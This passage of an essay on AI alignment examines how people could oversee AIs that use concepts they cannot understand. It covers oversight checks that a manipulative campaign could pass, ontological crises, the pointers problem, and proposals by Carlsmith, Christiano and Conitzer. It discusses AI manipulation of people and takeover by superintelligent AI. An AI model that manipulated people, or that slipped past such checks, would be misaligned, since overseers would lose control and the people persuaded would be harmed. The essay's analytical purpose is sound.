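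The language is also meant to support a chain of increasingly capable AIs. For example, a simple AI cares about a diamond as a basic object, and the next one models the world as clouds of atoms. The measure of comprehensibility should automatically find the part of the more complex model that corresponds to the diamond. The simple AI could then tell which plans would preserve the diamond and whether they did anything strange and unnecessary to it.

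One critic objects that the proposal restates the problem. Alignment research is trying to produce almost exactly this kind of AI, one that is useful because it knows things people don't, yet thinks only in a language that keeps its plans answerable to them. If the simple AI can judge the complex one's plans, some step must connect the new ideas to the old values, and the critic suspects that the chain only moves this step around. The critic also doubts that anyone could tell which concepts an AI was using, since a "conceptual Doppelgänger", a different concept that serves the same function, could replace a forbidden one unnoticed. Forbidding concepts is even harder when people cannot use those concepts to specify what they are forbidding.

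The proponent accepts that defining such a language more or less restates the problem, but says the proposal adds a specific principle for solving it. If the AI can think only in the special language, a harmful Doppelgänger should be unable to form. The proponent also says the scheme isn't meant to be practical and still needs a full formal statement.

This reply answers the objection that the proposal is empty, but not the doubt about whether it would work. The proposal depends on a measure that nobody has defined precisely enough to test. That measure would also have to account for combined effects. People might understand how each of a thousand ordinary advertisements affects them, yet be unable to understand the effect of all of them together. A measure that approved the advertisements one at a time would miss the combined effect, and one that judged every combination might require the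 understanding that people lack.

### Two campaigns with the same results

The four approaches establish quite different things:

| Approach | What a good result establishes | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The statement follows from the axioms and definitions | The statement means what they intended |
| Delayed scoring | Past forecasts matched the recorded outcomes | The records are right, and the next case is like the earlier ones |
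| Mechanistic anomaly detection | The internal activity resembles that in trusted cases | The trusted cases were sound, and the detector measures the right things |
| Comprehensible properties | If the theory holds, the plan works only in ways people could follow | The measure of comprehensibility, which is still undefined |

People can combine these checks, and a plan that passes several is safer than one that passes only one. But any verdict based only on a list of checked effects must be the same for two ideas with the same list, however much they differ in other ways.

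Suppose the AI that studies memes designs two campaigns to get people to boil their drinking water, using principles that nobody understands. The overseers run one campaign in each of two similar towns. In both towns, the share of people who boil their water rises from 60% to 80%, as the AI forecast, and stays there for five years. The campaigns cost the same, illness falls by the same amount, and nobody complains, so delayed scoring gives them identical marks. A formal proof that each campaign stayed within its budget would not distinguish them either.

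One campaign got people to see that their neighbours who boiled water fell ill less often. The other taught people to obey any notice with a certain seal. In the sixth year, a swindler puts the seal on a notice telling people to hand over their savings. Hardly anyone obeys in the town where people learned from watching their neighbours, but most people do in the town where they learned to obey the seal.

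Anomaly detection might have flagged the campaign with the seal if the AI's trusted cases had all relied on people noticing things for themselves. The campaign might have passed the measure of comprehensibility, since everyone understands obeying a notice. The overseers could have caught the difference by putting up a harmless false notice with the seal, and they could add that test to their list. But another pair of campaigns could then give the same results on every test in the longer list and still differ in some other way. The overseers would have had to understand how the campaign worked to know that the seal was worth testing.

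## Directing unfamiliar concepts toward ends people endorse

Suppose the AI that studies memes is completely honest about its next campaign. It reports that the campaign will raise a property of society that its principles track and nobody else has a concept for. This report is honest because it matches what the AI believes. The overseers then ask whether raising the property would be good. The AI may have no belief about that, and the overseers have never thought about the property. There may not yet be an answer to how they should value it.

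An AI that makes plans still has to treat the property in some way, because ignoring it amounts to giving it a value of zero.

### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

The same difficulty can arise within a single mind, because its goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the mind replaces that model, the goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to judge how well a state of the world meets its goal.

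An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever it believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and the readings are only a proxy, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. Let U(s) be the value of a state s in the old model. For each state s′ in the new model, the agent uses probabilities P(s | s′), which add up to 1, to express how far s′ corresponds to each old state. The new value is the weighted average

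U′(s′) = sum over s of P(s | s′) U(s).

American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above his land, however high. Suppose a landowner's model has two states, "nobody is on my property", worth 1, and "an intruder is on my property", worth 0. Once people have invented the airplane, he needs three states: nothing in the field or the sky, someone walking across the field, and a plane passing high overhead. The first two keep their old values. For the plane,

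U′(plane) = P(nobody | plane) × 1 + P(intruder | plane) × 0.

If he divides the probability evenly, the plane is worth 0.5. He could build towers that keep planes away, but they would attract sightseers, and there is a 30% chance that one would trespass. The towers are therefore worth 0.7, so he builds them. If he had set P(intruder | plane) at 0.2, the plane would have been worth 0.8 and he would not have built them.

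Nothing in the rule favours 0.5 over 0.2. The landowner isn't uncertain about any fact, even though P looks like an ordinary probability. He knows exactly where the plane is, so looking more closely won't help. The map from an AI's states to human ones had similar gaps when the doctors asked whether a healthy carrier was "sick". A reporter could warn about such a gap, but the landowner still has to decide whether to build the towers.

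The rule also prevents him from valuing any new state more than an empty field, even if the plane is bringing a doctor, because an average of 0 and 1 is never more than 1.

De Blanc tries to determine P from the structure of the two models. Each model specifies how likely an action is to lead from one hidden state to another, and how likely each state is to produce a given sensor reading. He looks for two maps, one from the new model to the old and one back, that let each model approximate the other's predictions. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. His program adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch.

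In his test, an agent models its world as a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can observe only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor and divided the middle square of the five about equally between the two middle squares of the original four. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other square was worth 0, which seems the natural result.

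This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If the goal had been to stand in the second of the four squares, the new second square would be worth 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. Translating that goal to the new model and back would leave the old second square worth 0.85 and the third worth 0.14. After five such round trips, the values would be 0.57 and 0.40, so the agent would only weakly prefer the square it was supposed to reach. The goal of standing at the right end would be almost unchanged.

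Structure also can't separate states that behave alike. Suppose the old model has one state for a real diamond and another for a fake that no action or reading in the model could distinguish from it. Swapping the two would leave every prediction the same, so the correct map and the swapped map would get the same score, even though an agent using the swapped map would protect the fake instead of the diamond. De Blanc calls his own method ad hoc. It is too slow for large models, and different runs of his program produced different maps.

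With the airplane, people could instead ask what a landowner's control of the sky was for. It served purposes such as protecting his crops and privacy, which a plane high overhead threatens very little, and Congress eventually opened the upper air to planes. If a value mainly serves deeper ones, people can rebuild it from those in new terms, so an ontological crisis need not be a disaster. But this works only while the deeper values still make sense in the new model. Even then, a landowner who cherished owning the sky for its own sake would have lost something.

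### Whether factual questions can stay free of values

The landowner was translating his own goal. An AI that acts for someone else has to find that person's goal in its own model of the world. Alignment researchers call this the pointers problem. People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe, such as whether their friends are happy or the diamond is real. These are latent variables in a person's own model, and the AI has to work out what each one refers to. Some may refer to nothing. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* mentions people who care what happens to ghosts, which poses a difficulty for an AI that knows ghosts don't exist.

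ELK appears to avoid much of this problem because the AI would learn to answer factual questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and people would apply their own values to the answers. But the mirrored dog example suggests that people extend a concept partly according to what they value, and researchers deliberately leave values out of the training questions. Critics therefore claim that factual questions alone can't teach an AI how to extend people's concepts to very unfamiliar situations.

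Even a question that sounds purely factual, such as "Is anyone on my property?", can require a decision. Thousands of correct answers about walkers, carts and stray cows would not show whether a plane flying overhead counts. People had to decide that, and their wish to fly was a reason to decide that it does not.

The critics presented this as a claim they hoped to prove. Even if they are right, a model trained on human writing has learned much about human values from that writing, and it might correctly predict that people would exempt planes. But its factual answers would then depend on its beliefs about what people value, and a mistaken belief could produce a wrong answer that looked like a report of fact.

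Christiano and colleagues would handle some unclear cases by asking about causes, as they do with the chair that someone may have swapped. Suppose an AI has to put a strawberry on a plate, and it assembles an object from atoms. People may have no settled view on whether the object is a strawberry, but they can ask how it came to be there. An ordinary strawberry comes from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI had done anything unusual. An honest reporter could not give that history for the assembled object, so people would know to reject it, even though it might have been just as good to eat.

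### Values that survive new ideas

A mind has to learn a great deal before it can have large effects on the world, and learning changes it. *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values* examines whether its values must change too. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2023) in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, suspects that values and understanding may not separate cleanly, at least until a mind has settled on pursuing a fixed kind of world. If the two don't separate, a mind with alien concepts may also have shifting values that people can't follow. He compares such a mind to Neurath's ship, whose sailors must replace its planks at sea.

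He concludes that if a mind has to explore far on its own, people need to know beforehand what its ultimate ends are and that they will stay the same. This is a lot to ask, but people who knew a mind's only ultimate end could predict the direction of its effects without understanding any of its ideas. Similarly, someone who can't follow the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves can still predict that he will win.

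However, a mind's early behaviour reveals little about its ultimate ends, because almost any end gives it reason to gather knowledge and resources first. An honest AI could report what it is trying to do, which would let people correct its search for plans instead of only vetoing the plans it finds. But Tsvi's *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023) suggests that accurate reports about what an AI wants may be much harder to design and test than reports about what its actions will cause.

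Benson-Tilsen also argues that nobody has concepts good enough to state the requirement. For example, people might want an AI that regards itself as possibly flawed at every level, including in its attitude to correction. A utility function, the usual mathematical description of a goal, captures only part of that idea. He proposes examining "value", "flaw", "agent" and many related concepts together, because revising one raises questions about the others. He calls this merely the obvious thing to try and has not tested it.

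A research programme on value generalisation would take a more direct approach by building AIs with an explicit mechanism for extending human values to situations no human has met. Its founder points out that an AI can test a factual concept against the world and drop it if it isn't useful. An AI might predict events well without the concept "human". But if people care about humans, the AI's values must still include something that represents them, and no measurement shows whether it does so correctly.

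The founder thinks people do this partly by instinct. They notice that a situation is unfamiliar, pick out the features that matter, and weigh their concepts to reach a verdict. He considers language models good at the weighing but poor at picking out features. In an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. When the founder described the chicken to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a small, pale, stupid fellow, the model recognised the resemblance to the story but still took the fellow for a human. This shows very little by itself, since a person given only that description might well have made the same mistake.

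The founder hopes to test, and partly prove, that an AI generalises values at least as well as any human would. Researchers can test this for the chicken, because they know what people say when they see one. The harder objection is that no human has judged an alien concept, so researchers have no known answers to check the AI against. The programme's best reply is that noticing unfamiliarity would be useful even without the rest, since an AI that knew it had gone beyond what people's values cover could stop and ask. The founder also admits that the same skill would make AIs more capable in general, and he would prefer to develop it early, in weaker systems.

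### Strange motives and safe refusals

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that people need an AI whose values can survive unlimited growth. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training gives AIs a messy set of strange drives. They think a superintelligent AI would take over the world and satisfy those drives until nothing people value remained.

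Carlsmith finds it plausible that the motives of advanced AIs will be strange, and he grants for the sake of argument that even slightly wrong values would lead to a worthless world if an AI optimised hard enough for them. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, escape or seize power. These refusals apply to the AI's actions, not to the long-term state of the universe, and they have to work only in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets.

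Suppose an AI has a slightly alien concept of honesty that wrongly approves one dishonest plan in 10,000. If it takes the first suitable plan that its concept approves, it will rarely choose a dishonest one. If it searches a million plans for the one it rates most honest, about 100 of them will be mistakes, and it will choose a mistake if one of them scores highest. Carlsmith expects an AI that uses a concept to limit its behaviour to be safer than one that maximises the concept. He compares this with image classifiers, which can make mistakes no person would make and still be reliable enough to use.

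He also observed that when AIs had misbehaved, it was mostly for reasons people could understand, such as completing a task. But a motive people can understand doesn't protect them if the AI is willing to act on it.

Carlsmith concedes that people will find it harder to predict how an alien motive applies in a new situation. An AI that also has long-term goals might find a harmful plan that none of its refusals cover. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AIs smarter than people. If developers have to do it, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

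If his approach works, people don't have to decide how much to value an alien concept. They can ask the AI that studies memes to reduce illness without manipulating anyone, and it can use its principles only as a means to that end. But the AI then has to decide whether methods of persuasion that nobody has considered count as manipulation.

### Extending a concept as people would

That decision is partly philosophical, as Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Philosophers often propose a general account of a concept, test it on strange cases, and adjust the account or their intuitions until the two fit. For example, someone might say that knowledge is a true belief held for good reasons. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief about the time is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people would hesitate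 to say she knows the time, so the account needs changing.

An AI would have to do the same for concepts such as honesty and harm. Carlsmith thinks there may often be no objectively correct way to extend a concept. His example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, a question on which people could extend their existing moral practices in different ways. They may still care a great deal about which way an AI chooses, because one of those ways is in some sense theirs. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of this kind of philosophy, but he worries more about making sure that they do it instead of some alien version.

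When an AI is unsure, it can often ask people, but manipulation is an important exception. The method of persuasion may be too complicated to explain, or there may be no time. The AI may also know that its description of the method will determine whether people call it acceptable. It would then have to decide what counts as manipulation before it could ask the question fairly. Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation of people by AIs could be a permanent catastrophe.

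He doesn't conclude that people must solve philosophy before they build advanced AI. An AI needs no subtle theory to recognise that killing everyone or lying about its motives is wrong. People also often make philosophical mistakes, and they can usually correct them. He wants people to handle the next few steps well without having to know every step after them. He thinks an AI whose idea of honesty is somewhat unlike the human one may still act honestly in the cases that matter.

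Carlsmith adds that borderline cases often matter less. For example, a self-copying pattern in a computer grid is a doubtful case of life, and it also lacks most of what people value in living things. This is reassuring about odd instances of familiar concepts but less so about alien concepts, because an unfamiliar kind of mind could be a borderline case of every concept people have words for and still matter enormously.

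### Leaving the hardest questions to later

Christiano and colleagues propose that people postpone such questions instead of asking an AI to settle them. Their idea needs only narrow questions, such as whether someone is safe and fed. A person may be unable to judge the distant future, but with honest answers she can judge the next 24 hours. She might prefer a future self who has eaten tomorrow to one who has missed a meal. That self then chooses whom to trust next, and so on. People would usually pick their own future selves, but they could also pick someone wiser, or a machine.

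If all goes well, someone far along this chain will understand enough to judge things that nobody can judge today. The AI would choose its actions now by predicting what that person would think of them. It could do this without predicting her opinions in detail, by keeping people safe, gathering resources they could later use in many ways, and waiting for them to decide. The AI that studies memes would hold back any campaign whose value depended on a property nobody yet understood.

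Small errors at each step could send the chain off course. Christiano and colleagues answer that people have always taken this risk, because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. They offer the scheme as a rough illustration. It assumes, among other things, that an AI can keep people safe fairly easily while competing with other AIs, and that the people involved reason sensibly.

Narrow questions will not reveal subtle manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows a man a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the man decides to devote his life to making paper clips. He has eaten well and nobody has hurt him, so questions about any particular day would not reveal a problem. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing him with the people he might otherwise have become. If he could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements that seemed equally harmless to him beforehand,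 perhaps 999 of the resulting men would think little of paper clips. The AI could then discount the manipulated man's conclusion without knowing how the manipulation worked.

This doesn't require the AI to have a correct concept of manipulation, which is an advantage over asking it to extend the human one. But an unusual result can be a good one. Suppose people slowly go mad in almost every atmosphere except the one they are used to. The average over many atmospheres would then favour madness. Christiano and colleagues would correct for this by favouring the conditions people are adapted to. The average would also fail if the manipulation were common. If every advertiser used the same principles about memes, most of the 1,000 men might reach the marketer's conclusion. The AI would also have to say what would have happened in worlds that never existed, and Christiano and colleagues are not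 sure it could.

An AI might also find it easier to make future people satisfied than to serve them well. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have people from one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI would gain nothing by making people easy to please.

### Humans who serve ants

The plan to postpone hard questions depends on people eventually becoming wise enough to answer them. Conitzer gives a reason to doubt that they will. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could imagine, so he instead imagines ants that have humans serving them. He assumes that the humans can do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it. In seven short fictional memoirs, the humans describe the results.

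| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and kill anteaters, without studying the world | Disease destroys many colonies and the humans don't know why |
| Anything that gives them the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the ants |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and go on building bridges |
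| Tell the ants what they learn, without intervening | The ants learn where food is but can't understand infection |
| Act on what they learn, but only in ways ants recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use a fungicide, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill and its surroundings as they are | They fill Mars with laboratories to protect ants that can never leave Earth |
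| Whatever the ants would want if they understood it | A council argues over theories and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

Christiano and colleagues' plan would avoid several of these failures. It lets an AI use methods that people don't understand, as long as people can understand the result. The humans could use the fungicide, because ants can tell a living colony from a dead one. Requiring the humans to report honestly how many ants were about to die would rule out anteater farms.

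The plan would probably lead to something like the laboratories on Mars. The ants would be safe, and the humans would hold the resources of many planets until the ants decided how to use them. But the ants would never decide, because no later ant would know what a planet was. Conitzer assumes that neither ants nor people change their basic biology or merge with machines.

The council tries to decide on the ants' behalf. Conitzer doubts that its question is meaningful, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would be the council's own idea of what is good for ants. An AI that filled the gaps in human values would be in the same position.

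Unlike ants, people have writing and science, and over generations they have learned to judge many things their ancestors could not have imagined. Conitzer finds it plausible that language, culture and some help from AI could extend human understanding much further. But he doubts that anyone can be confident that nothing important lies permanently beyond it, and points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. Physicists nevertheless test and use quantum theory very successfully, so people may be able to judge more than they can grasp intuitively.

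People could also decide that safety is enough. The protected ants miss most of what the universe offers, but they are alive and nobody farms anteaters near them. Conitzer allows that people might settle for a similar outcome, provided that researchers admit what it leaves out. He also accepts that existing approaches may suit AIs that surpass people by less than people surpass ants, and these are the AIs Carlsmith most wants to make safe.

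Much may depend on whether there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, a superintelligent AI might discover how people ought to value something they cannot conceive of. Conitzer asks whether people would accept the answer if it were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard. If there are no such facts, the council has nothing to discover, and the ants will have no view about space travel unless they somehow grow into creatures that do.
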